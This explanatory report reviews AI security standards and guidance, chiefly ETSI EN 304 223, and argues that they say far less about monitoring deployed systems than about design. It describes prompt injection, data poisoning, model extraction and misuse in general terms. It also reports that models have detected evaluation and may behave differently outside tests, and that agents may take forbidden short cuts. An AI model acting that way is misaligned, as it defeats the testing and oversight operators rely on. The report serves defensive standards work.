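# Gaps in security standards for deploying and monitoring AI systems

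## What are AI security standards, and which of them apply after a system is released?

AI security standards set out what organisations should do to protect AI systems against attack and misuse. An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools and infrastructure through which people use it. A bank's customer chatbot, for example, consists of a language model, the bank's instructions to it, the account records it can look up and the servers it runs on. An attacker may target any of these. Ordinary software security covers part of the problem, but the rest arises from how models work. They learn from data that outsiders may have tampered with, and many take instructions in the same plain language as the material they process.

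The main documents cover an AI system's whole life, from design to deletion, but they give much more guidance on building it securely than on monitoring it once people use it.

### From advice to law

National cyber agencies publish guidance, which is voluntary advice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on AI in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed it. A code of practice is also voluntary, but it sets numbered requirements that an organisation either meets or does not. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on the NCSC's guidance and groups its requirements under 13 principles. A standard is a text agreed by the members of a recognised standards body. A law, unlike guidance or a code of practice, is mandatory.

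The UK government wrote its voluntary AI security code partly as a basis for a standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published the resulting text in April 2025 as a Technical Specification. ETSI's *Understanding standards* explains that this format needs approval only from the committee that drafted it and suits cases where speed matters. In December 2025 the text became a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which needs the approval of Europe's national standards organisations. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a note from the trade association techUK, also traces the standard to the UK code, and the definition of end-users in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still refers to "the voluntary Code". National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw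 any of their own that conflicts with it.

The standards bodies differ in who participates. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, work through national representation, while organisations take part in ETSI directly. ISO and IEC are the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. ISO (2026) lists their newest document in the field, ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI systems, with a publication date of October 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes frameworks, taxonomies of attacks and research reports, several of which ETSI cites.

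A standard is not binding by itself. European Union law defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". ISO/IEC (2021) state in their shared drafting rules that legislation, or a contract that refers to a standard, can oblige someone to follow it. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system can write EN 304 223 into the purchase contract, and the supplier then has to comply.

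In the EU, an organisation that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission requests the standard to support a particular law, reviews the finished text against that law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies once the standard is cited. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* lists cyber security among their subjects. The cyber security draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is numbered prEN 18282 and went to CEN's members for enquiry in May 2026.

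The verb in a standard's provision shows whether it is a requirement or a recommendation. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as a criterion that can be objectively verified and from which an organisation may not deviate if it wants to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which means the drafters think a course is particularly suitable but leave others open. Under ETSI's standard, operators "shall" log what the system and its users do and "should" analyse the logs. An operator who collects logs but never analyses them has therefore broken no requirement on analysis. The UK government uses the same verbs and explains that "shall" indicates a requirement for the voluntary code, so it binds only those who have chosen to follow the code. Some documents contain no requirements. ETSI bars the word "shall" from its technical reports and guides, and ISO describes ISO/IEC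 27090 as guidance, although it is an International Standard.

Two of the ISO/IEC drafting rules matter a good deal for monitoring. The first allows committees to include only requirements that someone can verify, which excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong". The second requires them to specify performance rather than construction wherever possible. In the rules' own example, a drafter should specify a table's stability and strength instead of four wooden legs. A requirement to "monitor adequately" would fail the first rule, and a requirement to install one particular kind of filter would conflict with the second. To write a good monitoring requirement, a committee needs to know how much detection to ask for and how to test that an operator achieves it.

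### Stages and roles

The UK government acknowledges that international frameworks do not define the AI lifecycle consistently, and it chose to divide the lifecycle into five phases. ETSI uses the same phases and maps them to the stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI concepts and terminology.

| Phase in EN 304 223 | Stage in ISO/IEC 22989 | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Design and development | Assessing threats, limiting the system's permissions |
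| Secure development | Design and development | Protecting data and infrastructure, testing |
| Secure deployment | Deployment | Telling users how the system works and where it fails |
| Secure maintenance | Operations and monitoring | Updates, logging, watching the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | Retirement | Deleting models, data and configuration details |

The names in the fourth row differ. "Maintenance" suggests patches and upkeep, whereas "operations and monitoring" explicitly includes monitoring. ETSI's single heading covers both upkeep and monitoring.

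The provisions that formally apply after release are those of the last three phases, but some provisions from earlier phases also matter then. For instance, ETSI lists the duty to create, test and maintain an incident management plan under secure development, though an operator will need that plan mostly when something goes wrong in use.

ETSI assigns its provisions to roles. A developer is any organisation or person responsible for creating or adapting a model or system. A system operator is an organisation responsible for deploying a system within its own infrastructure, for its ongoing maintenance, or for both. The UK code of January 2025 made operators responsible only for embedding or deploying the system, so ETSI's addition of maintenance makes it clearer who looks after a system once it runs. One organisation can hold both roles. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model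 is an operator, and if it retrains the model on its own correspondence, it becomes a developer too. Under the AI Act, developers can be "providers" and operators can be "deployers", though an operator that changes the system may also become a provider. ETSI also names data custodians, who control data permissions and data integrity, along with end-users and affected entities.

### What monitoring means

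*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST, 2026) defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection. This definition covers both a single evaluation six months after launch and a program that inspects every message as it arrives. The paper defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation. It considers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out wider measurements such as economic trends.

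Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a question attached:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its quality high?
- security: is the system secure against attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
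- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

They acknowledge that the categories overlap. Their definition of security monitoring is also a little narrower than the question beside it, because it refers to measuring where a system is potentially vulnerable. Operators also need to know whether somebody is currently attacking the system, and the term usually covers both.

Security monitoring differs from testing before release because it has to deal with any attack that occurs in real use, including ones the testers didn't think of. Suppose testers send an e-mail assistant a thousand messages containing known tricks, and four of them work. The developer fixes those four failures and releases the product. Monitoring then begins on real users' mail, where it should detect, for example, that the assistant has forwarded a customer's inbox to a stranger.

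The same measurement can help an operator monitor both security and accuracy. For example, a model that flags fraudulent card payments may begin to miss more of them. The cause may be drift (a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour), such as a change in customers' spending habits, which is a matter of functionality. It may also be data poisoning, an attack in which a criminal slips mislabelled payments into the data the bank uses to retrain the model. ETSI lists both data drift and data poisoning as reasons to analyse logs. An operator who watches only the error rate will see that something is wrong but won't know which of the two caused it. Other attacks don't change the error rate at all, such as copying a model by collecting its answers, because the attacker wants those answers to be right.

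Rao and colleagues give three general reasons why testing before release is not enough. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. A model may give different responses to the same input. And some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently outside tests. How much each reason matters depends on the attack.

### The attacks

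In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page, an e-mail or a code comment, so that the model follows them. ETSI counts the indirect form, in which the instructions arrive inside such material, among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, although its list of definitions omits the term. Testers can try every injection they know before release, but attackers can later write new ones and put them on pages created after the test.

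Data poisoning plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from. An attacker might teach a spam filter to let through any message that contains a certain odd phrase. The filter would still do well on ordinary tests, because testers have no reason to try that phrase. ETSI warns that developers who train on public data are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where the data came from, so that they can check their data when someone reports an attack. If a system keeps learning from user feedback after release, it can be poisoned then too.

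An attacker can also copy a model by sending it a very large number of queries and using the replies to build the copy, which is called model extraction. (ETSI defines a related attack, model inversion, in which the attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from the outputs.) Developers who let outside customers query a model through a programming interface must apply controls against attacks made through that interface. ETSI's example is limiting the rate of access, which slows reverse engineering. Developers can test before release that the limit works for one account, but they need to examine live traffic to find out whether someone is spreading the queries over two hundred accounts, and each query may look harmless on its own.

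Legitimate users can misuse a model without breaking into it, by asking for help with something harmful, such as writing a fraudulent letter or malicious code. Developers can test in advance whether the model refuses a list of bad requests, but the harm often depends on the user's purpose, which a test prompt lacks, or on a series of requests that are each innocent on their own. Purpose is also hard to determine through monitoring. Rao and colleagues report that Clio, the AI company Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, cannot definitively establish what a user intended.

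Agents are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps. An agent acts without authorisation when it does something its operator has not permitted, such as deleting records or contacting an outside server. An injection or a malicious user may cause this, but an agent may also take a forbidden short cut to a legitimate goal without any attacker involved. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier NIST observation that an agent may produce different results when a user gives it the same task twice, so a clean run in testing is one sample out of many possible ones. Operators also connect agents to new tools and data after release, which the tests did not cover. If the model recognises tests, the sample may be biased as well as small.

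Drafting committees have not yet adopted all of these terms. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the European draft prEN 18282 covers poisoned data, poisoned model components, inputs that cause a model to make a mistake, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection fits loosely under inputs that cause mistakes. An agent that exceeds its permissions without any attacker would be covered only as a model flaw, if at all.

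Testing before release remains the cheapest way to remove known weaknesses, and nobody in this literature proposes abandoning it. But each of these five problems leaves something that an organisation can discover only by monitoring the system in use. This raises the questions of why there is less guidance for the stages after release than for those before it, and what a monitoring standard would have to cover.

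## How much less do standards say about deployment and monitoring than about design?

The European standard EN 304 223 is the easiest of these documents to measure because ETSI numbers every provision and assigns it to one of five phases. The standard does not give totals by phase, but counting each numbered provision once, including sub-provisions, gives 72, of which 57 fall under design and development. In the last column below, a provision that mixes "shall" and "should" counts as a requirement.

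| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Share of the 72 | Requirements ("shall") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | 26 | 36% | 18 |
| Secure development | 5 | 31 | 43% | 22 |
| Secure deployment | 1 | 5 | 7% | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | 8 | 11% | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 1 | 2 | 3% | 2 |

Design and development together have more than four times as many provisions as deployment and maintenance. Maintenance, which includes monitoring, also has the weakest wording. Three of its eight provisions are requirements, compared with about 70% of the provisions in design and development.

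ETSI's only deployment principle is about communicating with users. Operators must tell end-users how the system will use and store their data, give them guidance on using and configuring it, explain its limits and the ways it may fail, and inform them of security updates. The principle's fifth provision recommends that developers and operators help users and other affected parties during and after a cyber security incident. A bank launching a chatbot would learn from this principle what to tell its customers, but not how to restrict the chatbot's access on the first day or what to check in the first week. ETSI requires operators to test a system before they deploy it, but places that requirement under development.

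### What Principle 12 asks for

Principle 12, "Monitor the system's behaviour", has four provisions. The only mandatory one requires operators to log the actions of the system and its users, to support security compliance, incident investigations and vulnerability fixes. ETSI doesn't define an action. The bank could record that a customer sent a message at 10:14 and that the chatbot replied two seconds later, but not what either of them wrote, and argue that it had logged both actions. An investigator then couldn't check the customer's message for a prompt injection.

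Operators "should" analyse those logs to confirm that the model still produces the outputs they want and to detect anomalies, security breaches or unexpected behaviour. This analysis is optional, even though it is the step at which somebody would notice an attack.

Developers and operators "should" also monitor the internal states of their systems where this could help them address security threats or support later security analysis. ETSI does not define internal states either, but the phrase usually refers to the values a model computes between receiving an input and producing an output. An operator who uses a model through another company's API normally cannot see these values, so this recommendation is mostly for organisations that run the model themselves. Finally, both groups "should" track model and system performance over time to detect sudden or gradual changes that could affect security.

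In Principle 12, ETSI does not list the fields a log should contain or say how long to keep it. It also sets no threshold at which a change in performance should trigger an investigation, and no time limit for reading a log or acting on what it shows. An operator who reads the logs once a year therefore follows the recommendation as literally as one whose software checks them every minute. In a documentation provision in the section on development, ETSI recommends that developers state a "retention time" and a "suggested review frequency", so it evidently expected someone to choose such values. ETSI's implementation guide gives examples, but organisations can conform to the standard without following it.

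Readers easily mistake the ETSI standard's recommendations for requirements. The trade publication AI News reported that operators "must analyse logs" and that a major update triggers a requirement for new security testing, but the standard only recommends these steps. An operator who relied on the article would probably do more monitoring than ETSI requires, but a customer who relied on it might assume that a certified supplier was analysing its logs.

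### Provisions filed under earlier phases

The count depends on how ETSI assigned provisions to phases. Besides the incident management plan, at least four provisions from the earlier phases apply mainly after release. Three are in the development phase. They require operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems, require developers and operators to publish a policy telling outsiders how to report security flaws (a vulnerability disclosure policy), and recommend that developers log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model. The fourth, in the design phase, recommends that developers and operators continuously monitor their system infrastructure. Moving these four provisions and the incident management plan reduces the total for design and development from 57 to 52 and raises the total for deployment and maintenance from 13 to 18.

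A fair recount needs a rule that applies to all 57. A reasonable one is to move a provision if it deals mainly with a live system: its ordinary traffic, a change to it, or an attack, failure or newly discovered flaw. This rule covers the five above and five more:

- the ability to restore a known good state;
- an audit trail that includes the system's operation and supports incident response;
- new threat modelling whenever somebody changes a setting;
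- controls against attacks through a programming interface;
- notice to users before an operator updates a model.

Another eight provisions are borderline, because organisations would do the work both before and after release. They cover regular reviews of threats, warnings about threats that developers cannot fix, human oversight (two provisions), telling users about prohibited uses, encouraging staff to report risks, repeating data checks when a model learns from feedback, and telling users why an operator chose a poorly documented component.

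| Method of counting | Design and development | Deployment and maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's own filing | 57 | 13 |
| Five clearest cases moved | 52 | 18 |
| All ten that fit the rule moved | 47 | 23 |
| Eight borderline cases moved as well | 39 | 31 |

The earlier phases lead on every count, but the ratio falls from more than four to one in ETSI's filing to about two to one under the rule, and to roughly five to four if all the borderline cases move too. The raw count therefore exaggerates how little the standard offers an organisation that is running a system.

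The finding about monitoring is more robust, because most of the provisions that move are about preparation, recovery or informing people. Only four provisions in the standard, all of them recommendations, cover watching a running system for signs of trouble: monitoring the infrastructure, analysing logs, monitoring internal states and tracking performance. The nearest exception is that an organisation must maintain technical measures to support human oversight, but only if it relies on that oversight to control a risk. ETSI requires operators to keep records and have a plan for incidents, but only recommends the monitoring that would let them detect an incident under way.

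### Number and depth

A count also treats all provisions as equal, though some require much more work than others. ETSI has five provisions on staff awareness and training, as many as for the entire deployment phase and one more than for monitoring. One suggests using newsletters to spread news of threats. The provision on incident planning, by contrast, requires organisations to create, test and maintain two plans, which could take months.

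An even split between design and monitoring provisions is not obviously the right target either. Many protections have to be in place before release, and monitoring depends on early decisions because an operator cannot analyse logs that the system was not designed to produce. A standard could reasonably have twice as many provisions on design as on monitoring if the monitoring provisions were precise enough to follow and check. Principle 12 is both short and vague, which is a more serious weakness than the uneven split.

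Five researchers tried to measure vagueness directly in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). They reviewed three AI frameworks line by line: NIST's risk management framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner, and ALTAI, the European Union's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They recorded 136 security concerns and sorted them by cause, and four industry experts checked the results. One cause was the "under-defined process", where a text lacks the instructions people need to carry it out securely. The team identified this as a major source of risk in ALTAI.

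Principle 12 would fit that description, although the audit did not include EN 304 223. The researchers acknowledge that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were written for purposes other than security, so the total of 136 partly reflects criteria those documents were not meant to meet. They also cite a 2020 audit by Stevens and colleagues, which found 148 issues in three general digital compliance standards. A lack of provisions for ongoing monitoring was among the main issues, so the weakness may predate AI standards.

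### The 2023 guidelines

The balance is quite different in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 by the NCSC and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The UK government based its code on this guidance. Eight of its 17 headings cover work before release (four on design and four on development), and nine cover work after it (five on deployment and four on operation and maintenance). The text is less evenly divided, with three pages on design and one on operation and maintenance.

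The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, keeps most of the guidelines' advice on deployment but puts it in a different phase. The agencies had placed securing the infrastructure, protecting the model, planning for incidents and testing before release under deployment. EN 304 223 covers all four in its development phase and leaves only the advice to users in the deployment phase. Much of the imbalance in the raw count therefore comes from moving provisions between phases.

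The ETSI standard leaves out some of what NCSC and CISA recommend on monitoring. The two agencies cover monitoring a system's behaviour and monitoring its inputs under separate headings. For inputs, they advise organisations to monitor and log prompts and queries, within the limits of privacy law, and suggest explicitly detecting inputs that are designed to attack the model or are unlike its training data. Principle 12 of the standard mentions neither kind of input, and its phrase "user actions" is less specific than "prompts". The agencies also have a heading on sharing lessons, which includes joining information-sharing communities and publishing bulletins about vulnerabilities. ETSI kept the disclosure policy but left out the advice to join these communities.

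ETSI's standard improved on the NCSC and CISA guidelines in some ways. It made logging compulsory for anyone who claims conformity, whereas the guidelines only describe good practice ("you monitor and log inputs to your system") and contain no requirements. It also added the recommendation on internal states. A bank that followed the guidelines would know more about what to look for than one that followed the standard, but nobody could hold it to the guidelines.

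### Earlier surveys of the gaps

*Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, concluded that most standards focused on design, with few for development, deployment or monitoring. The researchers searched about 18,000 publications and analysed 415 from 2013 to 2023, including 323 academic papers and 41 documents from standards bodies. Their one example for monitoring was a 2021 ETSI report on ways to mitigate attacks. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned this mapping from Queen's University Belfast, and its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* states that the commissioned research informed the government's draft code.

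Martinez del Rincon and colleagues do not say how many standards cover each phase or how they classified a document that covers several. Their finding is therefore good evidence of the direction of the imbalance but poor evidence of its size. They expected the standards then in preparation to address the neglected phases. EN 304 223 meets that expectation for development, with 31 provisions, but it added only one requirement and three recommendations for monitoring.

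The Belfast team also noticed that industry's newer defences concentrated on monitoring inputs and outputs and on data firewalls, while companies waited for better algorithms. So companies were already building monitoring tools that few standards described. But hardly anyone had tested such defences in real use, and the team found academic evaluations only in laboratories. It predicted that most existing solutions would perform worse once millions of people used the systems.

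Research on AI security risks also paid less attention to the later stages. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a risk assessment by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University for DSIT, identified 100 relevant publications. Twelve discussed risks in planning, 22 in collecting and preparing data, 19 in model development, 10 in validation, and 7 in distribution and maintenance. Others covered the subject more generally. Including these, the groups add up to 110, so some publications must appear in more than one. Because the publications are studies of risk and not standards, they cannot be used to confirm the count of provisions.

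*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, identifies three main gaps in standards: tracing data and AI components throughout their life cycles, metrics and testing procedures suited to machine learning, and areas where the technology was too immature to standardise. All three affect monitoring. For instance, according to the report, users who know a system's normal error rates could treat a reading outside them as a possible sign of an attack, but only if reliable metrics have been defined. Systems that keep learning in use would need continuous checks on their data, behaviour and risks, which the report describes as feasible in principle but still a matter for research.

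The second survey is *Towards Secure AI* (2024) by CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. In the abstract, CETaS argues that updates to existing cyber security standards can resolve many of the difficulties, but that AI supply chains and generative AI bring new, quickly changing threats. It also urges standards bodies to offer specific ways to reduce vulnerabilities, in addition to identifying them.

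Both surveys support the objection that this comparison overlooks general security standards. Bezombes and colleagues report that the major ones, such as the ISO 27000 series, already cover event logging and staffing to analyse the logs. An organisation that follows them may therefore already be monitoring its AI systems, and a short Principle 12 would then avoid repetition.

The objection has some force for ordinary intrusions, such as a stolen password, but less for attacks on the model. Bezombes and colleagues themselves note that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard in that series, is at the level of the organisation, whereas choosing the right protections requires analysing each system. A general log of logins and network connections would not show that a chatbot had received new instructions from a web page. ETSI also did not avoid repetition elsewhere, since it wrote six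 provisions on infrastructure and six on supply chains, which general security practice already covers. It cites ISO/IEC 27001 as a reference for the principle on threats and risks, but not for Principle 12.

A separate review for the UK government did not name monitoring among the areas that most need work. According to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*, a team examined more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources published since 2020 and named five areas that need more work: data integrity, infrastructure security, risks involving end-users, the origins of data and models, and the disposal of models. The team studied research papers rather than standards, and researchers may have published plenty on detecting attacks that no committee has yet turned into provisions. Still, the list is a reason not to assume that monitoring is the largest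 gap in every part of the field.

### A contrary finding about ethics frameworks

Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. He compared the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk management framework, the IEEE 7000 series of engineering standards, and a method called Ethics by Design for AI. He concluded that these frameworks are more specific about deployment than about data governance and the initial training of models.

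His ratings give this conclusion only limited support. He rated each framework's coverage of data, training, deployment and monitoring as clear or partial. The AI Act is partial on data and training and clear on deployment and monitoring, which matches his conclusion. The IEEE series has the reverse pattern, and the other two frameworks are clear on all four stages, so each stage has three clear ratings and one partial. His conclusion therefore rests mostly on one person's reading of the AI Act.

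Catapang's finding and the count of ETSI's provisions could both be right. He studied ethics and governance, where deployment duties include documentation and human oversight, while ETSI puts human oversight under design. His early stages are also narrower than ETSI's, which include staff training, threat modelling, supply chains and testing. A framework could therefore have few provisions on training data and still have far more on design than on operation.

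He agrees with the other surveys on monitoring. He describes drift detection, auditing and accountability after deployment as underdeveloped, and says that most organisations invest heavily in releasing models and too little in governing them afterwards. He also compared how three of the frameworks define when somebody must intervene. The AI Act offers principles, NIST encourages thresholds without specifying them, and Ethics by Design for AI has no quantitative triggers.

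## What do current standards and guidance tell operators to monitor?

An operator who wants to detect attacks on an AI system must decide what to log, what to look for, how much suspicious activity should raise an alarm, how quickly someone must respond, and who should respond. Principle 12 of EN 304 223 covers the first two in general terms. Other documents add a lot of detail on those two, but thresholds and time limits are scarce, and some of the texts that could supply them are still drafts.

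### ETSI's implementation guide

The most detailed advice on meeting Principle 12 is in ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It developed from an earlier guide to the UK code, which the British government commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, illustrated the code with imaginary organisations, and ETSI uses the same four:

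- an organisation that runs a chatbot on another company's language model;
- a software company that trains and hosts a model for detecting fraudulent payments;
- a company that sells access to its own large language model;
- a small organisation that develops a language model and releases it openly.

ETSI suggests different logs for each organisation. The chatbot's operator would record timestamps, session identifiers and response times. The fraud-detection company would record attempts to gain access, the model's predictions and the transactions it flags. The company selling a language model would record fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), new deployments and usage data. The small organisation would record each round of training and who contributed feedback.

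For data protection reasons, ETSI advises the chatbot's operator not to log full prompts or replies unless it anonymises them or explicitly needs them for troubleshooting. Without the full text, an investigator couldn't check a conversation for prompt injection, a serious security gap that the minimal log permitted by Principle 12 also leaves. The troubleshooting exception helps only if the operator switched on fuller logging before the attack. The chatbot example is narrower than ETSI's general advice on the same provision, which includes logging data flows and model outputs.

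ETSI suggests keeping the chatbot's logs for one year and the openly released model's logs for six months. For the fraud model, it suggests "X years per financial regulations", a placeholder left in the published text. It generally advises choosing a period that supports incident investigations, but in the examples it gives other reasons, such as operational policy and debugging. If an attacker had been extracting data through the chatbot for eighteen months before the bank noticed, a one-year log would no longer show how the attack began.

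For detection, ETSI recommends alerting the chatbot's operator when failed queries "exceed a threshold", and the fraud-detection company when its model flags an unusually high number of transactions in a short period. Under its guidance, the company selling a language model looks for sudden spikes in requests, especially requests about sensitive topics or jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions), and the small organisation encourages users and operators to report odd behaviour by e-mail.

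Two of these alerts would miss attacks that matter to a bank. A successful prompt injection doesn't usually produce a failed query, because the chatbot still answers, but in the way the attacker wanted. And a criminal who poisons a fraud model wants it to flag fewer transactions, not more. ETSI partly covers the second case by recommending that the company also track its model's accuracy. But the company can calculate accuracy only once it knows which payments were fraudulent, and it may not learn that until customers complain weeks later.

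ETSI recommends setting benchmarks for accuracy, response time and error rate, but leaves operators to decide how far a reading may deviate from them. It is reasonable for ETSI not to give numbers, because fifty failed queries an hour would be alarming for a village council's chatbot and normal for a national bank's. But it could have offered a method, such as comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks and stating how large a difference should trigger a review.

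The guidance on timing is just as loose. ETSI's chatbot operator analyses its logs "regularly", and the company selling a language model holds "periodic" reviews. In the UK guide, Sotiropoulos defines "regularly" according to risk, from continuous, daily or weekly checks in high-risk cases to quarterly or annual ones in low-risk cases.

ETSI has the chatbot's operator take no action on changes in behaviour over time, because the chatbot's model does not learn from users' prompts. This overlooks drift that could occur if the supplier alters the underlying model or if users and attackers change what they type. ETSI's example for the company selling a language model describes new slang and emojis getting past content filters, which could happen to the chatbot too. The small organisation also takes no action, because its model is new and does not learn in use. ETSI does not suggest when to reassess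 that decision as the model ages.

ETSI also recommends monitoring for systems that nobody can update any more. For an outdated chatbot, it recommends "enhanced logging" and a limit on requests. For an old fraud model, it recommends "enhanced monitoring" and a separate network segment. It doesn't explain what enhanced monitoring adds to ordinary monitoring. These operators depend on monitoring more than most, because the system's weaknesses will remain for as long as they use it.

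An assessor would struggle to check an operator's work against either guide. Sotiropoulos left out methods for verifying conformity because standards bodies write those separately, though he suggested his guide could inform test plans. ETSI's guide contains no requirements because it is a technical report.

### Advice on deployment and operation

Under each of the four monitoring provisions, ETSI refers readers to *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which CISA, the NCSC and partner agencies published in April 2024. In one of ETSI's examples, the fraud-detection company follows that document's advice to keep its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in separate protected storage. Joint guidance from May 2026 covers agents.

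*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, divides the lifecycle into four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. For the operate stage, it recommends continuous monitoring, input validation (checking what goes into the system) and anomaly detection. It sorts safeguards into 15 families and marks the stages at which each applies. All 15 apply during operation, 14 during deployment, 13 during development and 12 during design. Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection is the only family that begins at deployment.

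This is the reverse of the pattern in EN 304 223, largely because the two organisations classify safeguards differently. ETSI assigns each provision to one phase, whereas RAND repeats a safeguard at every stage where it applies, reasoning that organisations must apply it differently each time. For instance, access control protects training data during development and customers' accounts during operation. RAND's table therefore supports the view that ETSI's raw count exaggerates the imbalance. But the table shows only whether a family of safeguards applies at a stage, not how much guidance RAND gives on it.

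RAND also ranks the safeguards within each stage by how much risk they could remove, using a weighted sum of threats from two published lists. It presents the ranking as a starting point, since organisations face different threats and have different protections. An operator with a small budget could use the ranking to decide what to do first.

Two ISO/IEC standards also belong in this group. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance on security threats to AI systems, so it cannot require operators to monitor anything. ISO/IEC 42001, which arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* lists as a related standard, covers AI management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Bezombes and colleagues observed that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 is at the level of the organisation, and the same limitation probably applies to ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate may show that a bank manages its AI in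 an orderly way, but not what the bank logs when someone uses its chatbot.

### NIST's unfinished documents

NIST is working on two sets of guidelines relevant to monitoring. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and invited comments until 30 January 2026. The framework groups security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft adds AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority to each subcategory of these outcomes, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. A bank that already uses the framework could therefore add AI to its existing program instead of starting a new one.

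The draft has three themes: securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first is about protecting an operator's own AI system. The law firm Goodwin Procter points out in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) that the draft recommends considerations rather than setting particular requirements, and is voluntary for most organisations. Participants at a January 2026 workshop raised the need for consistent terms and more specific guidance based on risk, according to NIST's summary. NIST planned to use their comments in the next draft, but it does not appear to have published one by late 2026.

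The second set is more likely to contain numbers. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular kind of system. Some controls leave values for each organisation to set, such as how often to scan for weaknesses, and an overlay can recommend those values. An AI overlay could therefore recommend how often an operator should review its logs.

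So far, the overlays include little of this kind. In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline for systems that make predictions, such as forecasting when equipment will fail or screening job applicants. Its table of 11 sample controls shows the kind of adaptation NIST proposes for each. NIST proposes a recommended value for only one, vulnerability scanning. For automated real-time analysis of system activity, it proposes only additional discussion. Event logging, audit record review and continuous monitoring are on a longer list of controls that NIST may include. NIST describes the whole selection as incomplete, so these choices may change.

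NIST also assumes that organisations using the overlays have already implemented its standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, and the overlays add what is specific to AI. This is a sensible answer to the objection that general security standards already require monitoring, because the overlays address attacks on the model without repeating those standards.

The work is running late. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. When NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October 2026, the newest technical document there was still the January outline. The title follows a 29 September executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the project covers the same kinds of system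 as before. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and the volume on agents is last in the planned order.

In a third project, NIST plans to revise its incident response guidance and examine how logging should change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This may lead NIST to update its general log management guide to cover events in a model's life cycle and the evidence investigators need. The road map sets no deadlines.

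### Guidance on agents

Agencies have published more specific monitoring advice for agents than for chatbots. One likely reason is that an agent's actions, such as opening a file or running a command, are easier to record and judge than the meaning of a conversation. On 1 May, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of it (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, restrict their privileges and monitor them continuously. In July the Directorate (2026) gave similar advice on agents used for cyber defence, and specified that organisations should monitor the agents' behaviour, decisions and use of tools.

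Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a longer list, in an addition to the technical standard for AI in government. It covers:

- whether an agent keeps to its rules and permissions;
- unexpected behaviour by individual agents;
- the order in which agents act, and how they interact with each other;
- how agents interact with their tools, memory and surroundings;
- error messages from failed tool calls;
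- misuse of tools, including injection attacks.

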